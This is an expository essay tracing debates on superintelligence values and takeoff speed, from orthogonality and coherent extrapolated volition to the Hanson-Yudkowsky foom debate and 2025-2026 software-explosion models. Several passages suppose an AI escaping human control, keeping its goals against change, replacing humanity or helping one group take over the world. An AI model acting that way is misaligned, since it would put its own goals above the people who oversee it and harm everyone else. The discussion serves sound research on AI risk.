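Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, can revive the older hope that a superintelligence would value human interests. They can argue that it should be better than people at discovering truths, so it should eventually discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong. Bostrom answered that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an AI might be an excellent planner and still lack the ability to understand them fully.

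In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argued that the realist's hope requires three contested claims to be true. There must be an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that has learned it must act on it. He called this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

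If someone gives the first claim a 50 per cent chance, and each of the others a 50 per cent chance if the ones before it are true, the probability that all three are true is 12.5 per cent. If the risk of catastrophe would otherwise be 10 per cent, this argument reduces it only to 8.75 per cent. These figures are invented, but anyone who wants to dismiss the danger on these grounds needs to be very confident of all three claims.

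The correct morality might also be bad for people. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considered the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters. A superintelligence that acted on this would rearrange all available matter to produce as much pleasure as possible, and human brains are not an efficient way to produce it. He suggested setting aside our galaxy for humans and other animals and letting the AI convert the rest of the accessible universe. A being that cared only about total pleasure would have no reason to agree to this, so people would have to build the exception into the AI from the start.

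### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon objected that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligence would escape human control concerns general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities at a much higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They accepted each claim in its own sense but denied that the two can be combined.

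A chess program can be superhuman and harmless because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about its electricity supply, its opponents and its owners. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine able to do that could not also ask whether winning matters. They imagine a much improved Go program that can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. In the usual story, the same program never concludes that it is better to keep promises or that some things are more important than Go, and they call the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

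Häggström replied that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. More intelligence makes someone less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that belief is false. The Go program could certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins" for this program, and the killing doesn't change the number of wins, it will correctly conclude that the killing is not bad.

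An AI also uses its current goal to judge whether to change that goal. To decide whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, a paperclip AI needs a standard of "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. It will usually find that switching would produce fewer. Häggström described an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip AI and all its paperclips unless it adopts the new goal, and offers to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip AI then rewrites its goal because doing so leaves more paperclips.

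The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not move beyond its narrow concern with paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. He admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a fixed final goal.

His reply answers the charge of ambiguity. A machine could be dangerous if it were good at planning across many subjects, and that ability does not require it to care about people. But the reply works only for a machine that judges everything by one fixed standard. If an AI has a loose collection of conflicting tendencies, as people seem to, nobody can deduce from its intelligence alone whether reflection would make it better or worse. The two sides also disagree less in practice than they first appear to, since Müller and Cannon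 accept that a badly designed AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage.

Häggström reports a suggestion by Armstrong that lies between the orthogonality thesis and the Moral Realism Tall Order. If an AI's goals change over time until they settle, the first view allows them to settle almost anywhere, and the second in only one place. Armstrong's suggestion is that there might be a limited number of end points, and that goals starting near one of them would settle there. The designers would then need to choose a good end point and start the AI close enough to it.

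### What people would want if they were wiser

Yudkowsky's early answer to what an AI should value was "humaneness", meaning the qualities people wish they had, such as compassion and fairness, rather than everything in human nature. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Goertzel doubted that this was well defined, because the result might depend on the method for combining different people's wishes. Majorities have also been wrong about important things, such as slavery, which most people once accepted. Goertzel gave belief in God as a current example of something that most people value but that he did not want to pass on to an AI. He pointed out that asking what people would wish for if they were wiser requires a standard of wisdom from somewhere else.

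Later in 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a very similar idea, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. "Extrapolated" refers to this imagined improvement, and "coherent" means that the AI should act only where the improved wishes agree.

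Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. If you know this and want to help him, you give him box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known more.

Fred's case is easy because he would choose what he wants if he knew one more fact. It is much harder to say what he would want after a thousand years of reflection, and the answer might depend on which books he read first. He might also come to want something that horrifies him now. Nobody has shown how to calculate this for one person, let alone for billions.

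Combining the wishes is a further problem, even when every individual is consistent. Suppose that three people rank three possible futures:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences are therefore circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller. An AI that acted only when people agreed would do nothing here. That may be the safest choice, but if people disagree about most things even after reflection, the AI would leave most things as they are.

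An important advantage of the proposal is that it aims to stop a few programmers from imposing their own morality on everyone forever. Yudkowsky also wanted to give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. If two rival countries both built one that followed the wishes of all humanity, each would have less to fear from the other's success.

### Voluntary Joyous Growth

Goertzel preferred to start from values that might apply to any mind. The first was happiness, but he rejected it as the only aim because the best possible universe might then be a single endless wave of pleasure with no thought in it. He therefore added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But an AI that aimed only at happiness and growth could painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones, and he thought humans would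 be obvious candidates for replacement. He added choice to protect them, and called the result the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

An AI can't maximise three things at once, so it has to weigh them against each other. Suppose that it scores two options out of ten on each value:

| Option | Happiness | Growth | Choice | Total with equal weights | Total if choice counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
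| Leave people alone | 5 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Replace them against their will | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

The AI replaces humanity if the weights are equal, but people survive comfortably if choice counts double. Goertzel did not fix the weights, and he accepted that free choice for everyone could not be an absolute rule. When two beings' wishes conflict, his principle favours the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. He considered putting choice first, which would protect people better, but disliked that everybody might then choose to play video games for ever.

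He hoped that compassion would follow from the three values, because people who help others usually get help with their own projects in return. He thought that moderate compassion might be an attractor, a pattern that tends to arise in many different systems, much like the resting places in Armstrong's suggestion. His evidence was that people in small tribes benefit from keeping each other alive. This is not very reassuring about a superintelligence, which might need human help as little as the paperclip AI does.

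The alternative Goertzel took most seriously was an AI ruler whose main goal is stability. It would keep the peace, make people prosperous and prevent anyone from creating dangerously advanced technology. He called this "AI Big Brother" and his own preference "AI Buddha". AI Big Brother would protect humanity more than AI Buddha would, but it would prevent most further development. Goertzel held his preference tentatively and wanted much more research with early AI systems before anyone decided.

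The proposals differ in whose benefit counts:

| Proposal | Whose benefit counts | Who could lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's philanthropic superintelligence (2003) | All humans, and probably many other sentient creatures | People who want much more than their share |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Whoever humanity would want to benefit after reflection | Animals and artificial minds, if people would not care about them |
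| Voluntary Joyous Growth | Minds of every kind | Humans, if others' happiness and growth outweigh their choices |
| AI ruler that preserves stability | Humans, roughly as they are now | People who want to become something more, and minds that the ruler never allows to exist |

Bostrom thought that the exact shares might matter little, because a superintelligence could create so much wealth that even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. He worried more that the builders would make it serve only themselves, which could be a disaster for everybody else even if the AI were perfectly aligned with them.

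### Controlled and uncontrolled explosions

In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the Singularity Institute, combined these arguments with Good's. They concluded that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could bring enormous benefits. Control meant having the right goals in place beforehand, since a fast takeoff might leave no time to correct them. They recommended that AI safety research advance faster than research on making AI powerful.

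In 2003, Bostrom thought that people should develop superintelligence with great care but "as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers, especially weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. For example, if nanotechnology carried a 10 per cent risk of destroying humanity and superintelligence carried a 20 per cent risk, people who developed nanotechnology first would have to survive both, and the total risk would be 28 per cent. If superintelligence came first and removed the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk would be 20 per cent.

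This assumes that waiting does nothing to make superintelligence safer. If the extra years of research cut its risk from 20 per cent to 10, the total risk of developing nanotechnology before superintelligence falls to 19 per cent, and waiting becomes slightly better. The case for haste therefore depends on how quickly researchers can learn to give an AI good goals, and in 2003 hardly anyone was working on that.

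## 2008 to 2021: the dispute over whether takeoff takes weeks or years

If an AI turned out to have a bad goal, people's chance of stopping it would depend on how quickly it was improving and whether anyone else had machines that could keep up. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated both questions in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, republished in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

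### One machine and a few days

Yudkowsky thought that a small project might find the insight that set off such an improvement. Hanson wanted a fuller statement of the case, and when none came he wrote a summary himself:

1. A machine intelligence can rewrite all of its code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts.
2. A mind that works on improving itself gets better at that work as it becomes smarter, so its growth speeds up.
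3. A system that grows faster than its rivals eventually overtakes them, however far behind it starts.
4. If the difference in growth rates is large enough, one computer could go "in a few days" from below human level to being able to take over the world.

Yudkowsky phrased his thesis differently but gave a similar timescale, hours to weeks. The third step is simple arithmetic. A machine with a thousandth of the rest of the world's ability would catch up in ten days if its ability doubled daily, because the rest of the world would hardly change in that time. The fourth step is the difficult one because nobody knew how fast a machine could improve itself.

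Yudkowsky expected AI to improve very quickly because an AI that could rewrite its own code would have no fixed part, unlike every earlier source of progress. Natural selection produced dinosaurs and cats, but the process itself hardly improved, apart from rare changes such as the evolution of sex. People have built up science and technology with much the same brains as the first farmers. With an AI, each improvement could make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would have to pass a threshold before it could "foom", or improve itself explosively. Below that threshold it would make no progress, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its own brain.

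In 2008 Yudkowsky used human evolution to answer the objection about diminishing returns. If each gain in intelligence required exponentially more effort than the last, natural selection should have taken longer and longer over each step from ape to human. He thought that selection pressure had been roughly constant and that progress had not slowed down. But this evidence covers intelligence only up to the human level, and the argument depends on the pressure having been constant. By 2013 he thought the pressure for intelligence had probably increased over time. A steady pace would then have required growing effort, which weakens his 2008 argument.

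### Engelbart's tools

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that wants investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked readers what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood the most powerful invention of his century long before most people did. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without having become radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs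 thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the debate, he compared two investors. One earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. The other puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests four fifths of the interest, so her wealth grows by 4 per cent a year and doubles about every 18 years. Yudkowsky likened Engelbart to the first investor, because his tools made his team only slightly better at making more tools.

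Yudkowsky also had a general recipe for adding strong feedback to a growth curve. Let y be the amount of time that researchers have spent thinking, and suppose that computer speed grows exponentially with it:

speed = e^y

For human researchers, y simply increases with the calendar. If the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest computers, their thinking time accumulates at the speed of the computers:

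dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

This goes to infinity at the finite date C, as in the speed explosion that Solomonoff and Chalmers described. Yudkowsky added a test for whether a feedback loop is strong, which is to imagine giving the researchers computers from six doublings in the future and see how much faster they progress. He guessed that ordinary chip engineers would barely benefit, and might double the speed of computers in 17 months instead of 18. Researchers who ran on the chips would work 64 times as fast.

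He did not consider the scenario realistic, and his recipe doesn't always produce an explosion. If the next advance in chips required ten years of thought, researchers running at 64 times human speed would finish in about eight weeks. But if research stopped producing improvements altogether, thinking faster would not help. Hanson objected in the comments that many loops of mutually helpful improvements do not accelerate growth, and that the model left out the usual parts of even the simplest economic growth models. The disagreement about Engelbart involves the same issue. An AI's abilities can drive its growth only as far as research depends on those abilities, and Hanson thought research depended on much else.

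### Hanson's weeks and months

Hanson expected extremely fast change too, but of a whole economy instead of one machine. Earlier in 2008, in an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divided human history into eras of roughly steady exponential growth:

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
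| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the speed-up is similar | about three weeks to three months | 60 to 250 times |

For the first two eras he used population, because most people lived near subsistence and output rose roughly in line with their numbers. The last row comes from dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60. Hanson's article gives a shorter range, "a week to a month". The difference may come from his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which estimated that industrial growth was still accelerating towards a doubling time of 6.3 years. Dividing that by 250 and by 60 gives nine days and about five weeks.

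The new era would need a cause that affected the whole economy. Improving one sector would not be enough, because even radical nanotechnology would mainly cheapen manufacturing capital, which Hanson put at less than 10 per cent of the American economy. Human labour is different, since about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly on wages. His favoured cause was therefore whole brain emulation, and he gave three reasons why it would speed up growth:

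- A factory can make a new worker much faster than parents and teachers can raise one.
- The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of a worker would start to fall at that faster rate.
- A faster-growing economy would spend more on computers, which would improve them faster still.

Hanson's argument requires only a very large number of cheap workers of ordinary human ability, whereas Good's requires machines that are better than people at designing machines. Hanson thought that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

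### How much can two transitions prove?

Hanson's calculation relies on two past transitions, and the evidence for the older one is thin. Genetic studies suggest that there were about ten thousand human ancestors two million years ago, and historians estimate that there were about four million people when farming began. The long doubling time before farming is calculated largely from those two estimates.

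The result also depends on the type of curve. Hanson fitted two models to the same history in his 1998 paper, revised in 2000. His preferred model treats the Industrial Revolution as one slow transition and predicts a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The other adds up separate exponential curves and needs an extra era in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, with a doubling time of 58 years. Growth speeds up less between eras in this model, so it allows a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years.

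In the only test he reported, Hanson fitted both models to data from before 1900 and used them to predict twentieth-century growth. World output grew 37-fold. The model with the extra era predicted 35-fold growth, while his preferred model, which gives the more startling forecast for the future, predicted only 22-fold.

Hanson's published figures have varied accordingly. He gave one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message from June 1998, and "days, not years" in a later version of his growth paper. More recently, in a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he allowed roughly a decade for the transition and expected the economy to double "every few months or faster" afterwards. He has also been less certain than some of his readers may have thought. He wrote on his blog that the magazine article opened too boldly, and that his draft had said only that such a change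 "may" follow.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano read the same history without dividing it into eras. His blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double each time since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On this reading, growth accelerated more or less continuously, along the kind of curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, until it slowed after about 1975. Hanson had tried a curve of this kind, but it fitted his data much less well and reached infinity in 2004.

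### Would one project get far ahead?

Both men were therefore willing to consider a takeoff lasting weeks, but their scenarios would look very different to someone living through them. In Yudkowsky's, one machine overtakes everybody else, while in Hanson's, thousands of companies and their emulated workers get rich together. People who own property or shares also get rich in Hanson's scenario, but people who live on wages may not.

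Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build emulations once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He doubted that the leading group could be much more than a year ahead. The first emulation would be too expensive to sell, so its makers would look for cheaper ways to run it. After some easy gains, they would depend on many small improvements. They would also need suppliers, customers and the approval of regulators, and rivals would learn from all of them. Hanson thought that, at most, a leading country might dominate the world as Britain once did.

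In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argued that being first had mattered less with each transition. Humans displaced chimpanzees because they could not share their discoveries with them, but farmers and industrialists could copy one another. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained little advantage over the rest of western Europe, which soon had factories too. A commenter replied that AI might break the trend, because code kept on a company's own servers is harder to copy than a farm that anyone can look at.

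In a reply to the emulation scenario, Carl Shulman argued that copying would change competition. The first project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies who shared its aims. It could test the copies for loyalty and restore them from saved versions if their values drifted. A government that did this in secret might get billions of years of expert work in a short time, and then extend its control over the planet. Hanson answered that companies would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, that even twins fight, and that ideological movements tend to split. Shulman thought that no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a company that made such copies in private hands.

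The fast growth Hanson predicts makes this problem harder for him. If the leading project is one year ahead of its rivals, its lead is worth about 5 per cent in an economy that doubles every 15 years, but twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000, in one that doubles every month. His picture of many roughly equal competitors therefore requires leads to shrink as growth speeds up, from a year to perhaps a few weeks. That may happen if secrets leak faster when everyone thinks faster, but efforts to keep secrets could speed up as well.

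In a separate post, Hanson listed the conditions that help one competitor pull away, such as products whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, and the conditions that keep competitors close together, such as leaks and shared standards. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. He emphasized how much the competitors' designs differ, how quickly a project's results feed back into its own work, and how much earlier gains help it make later ones. He thought these factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

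### Returns on thinking

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to turn the argument into a question that economists could study. In *New report*, which announced his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he called the central issue the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses its thinking ability to develop faster computers or better algorithms, which increase that ability, and then reinvests the gain. The question is whether this process dies out or grows explosively.

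He took the growth of human ancestors' brains over time as evidence that additional brain tissue had become more worthwhile, presumably because the wiring had improved. He warned that this growth doesn't show how much intelligence each extra gram of brain produces.

Yudkowsky also thought that human groups are surprisingly inefficient. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. If people combine their abilities so badly, a single large mind might have a big advantage over a crowd with the same total brainpower.

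Commenters on the announcement drew different conclusions. One guessed that teams work well up to about five people, and that the benefit of adding more then falls sharply. Another asked whether an AI would then have to be more capable than the best group of people before it did most of the work of improving itself. A third pointed out that thousands of physicists at CERN do things that no small team could. Chess may exaggerate the weakness of crowds, because a crowd can play only one move at a time and most voters consider the same few moves.

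### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book Bostrom expressed the issue as a fraction. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, gives the two parts as the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, which Bostrom called optimisation power, and the difficulty of doing so, which he called recalcitrance:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

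After the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so optimisation power rises with its intelligence, I. The result then depends on how recalcitrance changes. In both cases below, intelligence starts at 1, optimisation power equals I, and time is in years.

If recalcitrance is constant at 1, the equation is dI/dt = I. Its solution is I = e^t, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of about eight months.

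If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that it equals 1/I, dividing by it gives dI/dt = I². Separating the variables and integrating gives:

1 − 1/I = t, so I = 1/(1 − t)

This is singular growth, and it reaches infinity after exactly one year. The table adds a third case, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so dI/dt = 1 and growth is linear.

| Intelligence reached | Recalcitrance rises (equals I) | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance falls (equals 1/I) |
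|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 9 years | 2.3 years | 10.8 months |
| 100 | 99 years | 4.6 years | 4 days before the end of the year |
| 1,000 | 999 years | 6.9 years | 9 hours before the end of the year |

All three systems improve themselves, but the first would never cause a fast takeoff, while the last goes from 100 to 1,000 in a little over three days. Falling recalcitrance does not guarantee a fast takeoff, however. If it falls only slightly, growth resembles Moravec's cases with exponents just above 1, and the singular date may be centuries away. If it falls for a while and then levels off, growth eventually becomes an ordinary exponential.

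The ratio is useful for organising the arguments but not for choosing between them. It fits any history of progress, because one can always attribute slow progress to high recalcitrance and fast progress to low. A forecast requires measuring each part of the ratio separately, and nobody had done that by 2014.

Brundage collected several doubts about what such measurements would show. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that technologies improve faster when people spend more on them, and the crossover is dangerous only if extra effort produces extra progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, thought that AI might be limited by the same exponentially growing complexity that limits human intelligence. He mentioned that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Hanson repeated his view that "intelligence" is a name for being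 good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it. Brundage still considered a fast takeoff plausible enough to justify research.

### Christiano's definition

By this time "fast" and "slow" had become hard to compare, since Yudkowsky measured the rise of one machine while Hanson measured the growth of an economy. In a February 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano proposed a definition that anyone could apply using economic statistics. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise.

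Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, around six times the usual rate today. Suppose that output grows by 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent in four successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If growth in those four years is instead 5, 5, 10 and 40 per cent, output rises by only 70 per cent before the year in which it doubles, so the takeoff is fast. Hanson's estimate of three years from the first clear sign to annual doubling could describe either a slow or a fast takeoff.

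Slow takeoff in this sense is still very fast, and can even include a mathematical singularity. If output follows the curve 1/(T − t), which reaches infinity at date T, it doubles between eight and four years before T. The first one-year doubling begins only two years before T, so the takeoff counts as slow even though the curve reaches infinity four years after the four-year doubling ends.

Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving itself, somebody will probably build one that is mediocre at it. Companies will use the mediocre one because even modest help with research is valuable, so progress will already be faster when the excellent one arrives. He therefore expected AI to transform the economy before it reached the point Yudkowsky worried about. This also makes "slow" misleading,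 because he expected the large effects to start earlier.

Christiano also responded to the evidence from human evolution, where humans are only slightly different from chimpanzees biologically but enormously better at technology, which seems to show that a small change in a mind can have a huge effect. He replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build up a culture, so it had left large and easy gains in those abilities untouched. AI companies deliberately try to make their systems useful, so they would be less likely to miss such gains. This is a good reply as long as developers know what to aim for, but it is weaker if one missing component makes many separate abilities work at once, since developers might not see its value until they had it.

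### The argument in 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated these questions in autumn 2021. Yudkowsky did not expect a four-year doubling to come first. He thought regulation and slow adoption could keep AI from having much effect on output until a system was powerful enough to ignore them. In that case, people would get no warning from economic figures. Christiano thought any technology of such obvious value would attract so much money that its developers would find most of the improvements one at a time.

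Both sides could find support in AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The win looked like a sudden leap to the public, but progress inside DeepMind may have been gradual, and most of the program's components had appeared in earlier research. Christiano could also point out that few people had invested much in computer Go before DeepMind did, so a well-funded newcomer had room to jump ahead. By 2021 AI in general was attracting far more money than Go ever had. But gradual progress inside a company does little to help outsiders who see only the finished system.

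Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on, because they expected similar things to happen in the years before a takeoff. Eventually they found that they disagreed about how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school pupils. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave 8 per cent, and 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest problem, which under his rules was usually the sixth.

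In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI system and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each scored 35 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the minimum for a gold medal. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

Yudkowsky's forecast for the medal was therefore better, and Christiano's low figure for the hardest problem held up. Yudkowsky had given the medal twice the probability Christiano had, so the result should double the odds on Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give Yudkowsky's about a two-thirds chance. Christiano had said in early 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent.

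It is still only one event, and both men had thought it unlikely. It also fits Christiano's main argument rather well, because a worse version came first, though only a year earlier. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold, and needed up to three days for some of the problems. World output had not doubled in any four-year period by the end of 2026, so the dispute is still unsettled by Christiano's definition.

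### A city instead of a brain

Hanson's view that progress comes from many contributors has found new supporters among people who study AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In a 2026 *Science* article, the sociologist James Evans, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from large numbers of people and AI agents working together, and compare it to a growing city rather than a single enormous brain.

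This is a plausible description of how the work might be organised, but it doesn't determine how long a takeoff would last or who would control it. The emulations in Hanson's scenario also form a society, and he thought their economy might double in weeks. A city of AI agents could belong to thousands of competing owners, as he expected, or consist mostly of copies of one company's system, which would make it much more like Shulman's million loyal experts.

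## 2023 to 2026: calculating how fast AI could improve itself

Whether a takeoff lasts weeks or decades depends largely on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) argued that the difficulty would rise fast enough to prevent an explosion. He was willing to suppose that machines might approach human intelligence, but he denied that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He thought anyone claiming this needed to provide extraordinary evidence.

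### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but maintaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort at the end as at the beginning. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would have the same trouble, because the easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them.

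He also used the figure for chips against Bostrom. Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance assumed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which is not what happened.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, because any step that can't be sped up limits the whole process, as human work does when research is only partly automated. Self-improving machines would also need energy, raw materials and factories, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Nor can engineers go on shrinking transistors for long, since those in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

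His last objection is that better hardware raises intelligence only weakly. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, a factor of about 33 million, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power had grown exponentially in each field while results had improved only linearly.

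The last objection depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of winning. A program that gains 40 points a year improves linearly by rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 26 per cent a year. Neither description is obviously the right one. Thorstad could fairly answer that people who predict explosive growth should say which scale they mean and why it matters.

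The evidence about chips also supports the opposite reading. By doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace rose only 18-fold. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the difficulty. Real chips needed human engineers and ever more expensive factories, so this doesn't prove that an explosion is possible, but rising difficulty alone doesn't rule one out. Whether one could happen depends on whether the automated workforce would grow faster than the problems got harder.

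### Davidson's compute-based model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model of takeoff that built on Cotra's forecast. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and thought there was about an even chance that this would take less than three years.

The model tracks effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose AI that can do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, going from a fifth of tasks to all of them takes four years. But AI that can do a fifth of tasks would already help design chips and write software, and would attract more investment. If this raised growth to an average of a hundredfold a year, the same progress would take two years.

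Davidson later wrote *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) with Tom Houlden for the research organisation Forethought. According to the paper, the 2023 model covered hardware research, rising spending on computing and the effects of partial automation, while the new one covers software after full automation more carefully. Other researchers also turned to software, because the feedback is much quicker than with chips.

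### When software improves the researchers

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the software model in a simple form. Their paper is mainly a case for policies to prepare for such an explosion, and its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software. A doubles when programmers find a way to get the same result with half the computing power. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same labour, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

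The feedback appears once AI does all the research:

1. When A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many. Labour is therefore proportional to software quality, or E = kA.
2. Putting kA in place of E gives dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β+1), where c is a constant.
3. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β. Researchers express this with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, returns above one could produce hyperbolic growth, while with returns below one, progress would gradually slow even if investment continued. The exponents also quantify Bostrom's ratio, since λ determines how much extra effort helps and β determines how quickly recalcitrance rises.

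### Seventeen months to tenfold speed

Chan and colleagues took their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which studied three fields of AI. The averages across those fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. When software quality doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2^1.01, or 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by 31 per cent, and each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.

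The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing power needed for training. The next doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and so on. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes five weeks.

The same series adds up to a finite total:

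4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763) = 19 months

So the singular date comes only about two months after progress reaches tenfold speed.

| Improvement in software since the start | Time elapsed | Length of the latest doubling | Time left before the singular date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 14.5 months |
| 8-fold | 10.6 months | 2.6 months | 8.4 months |
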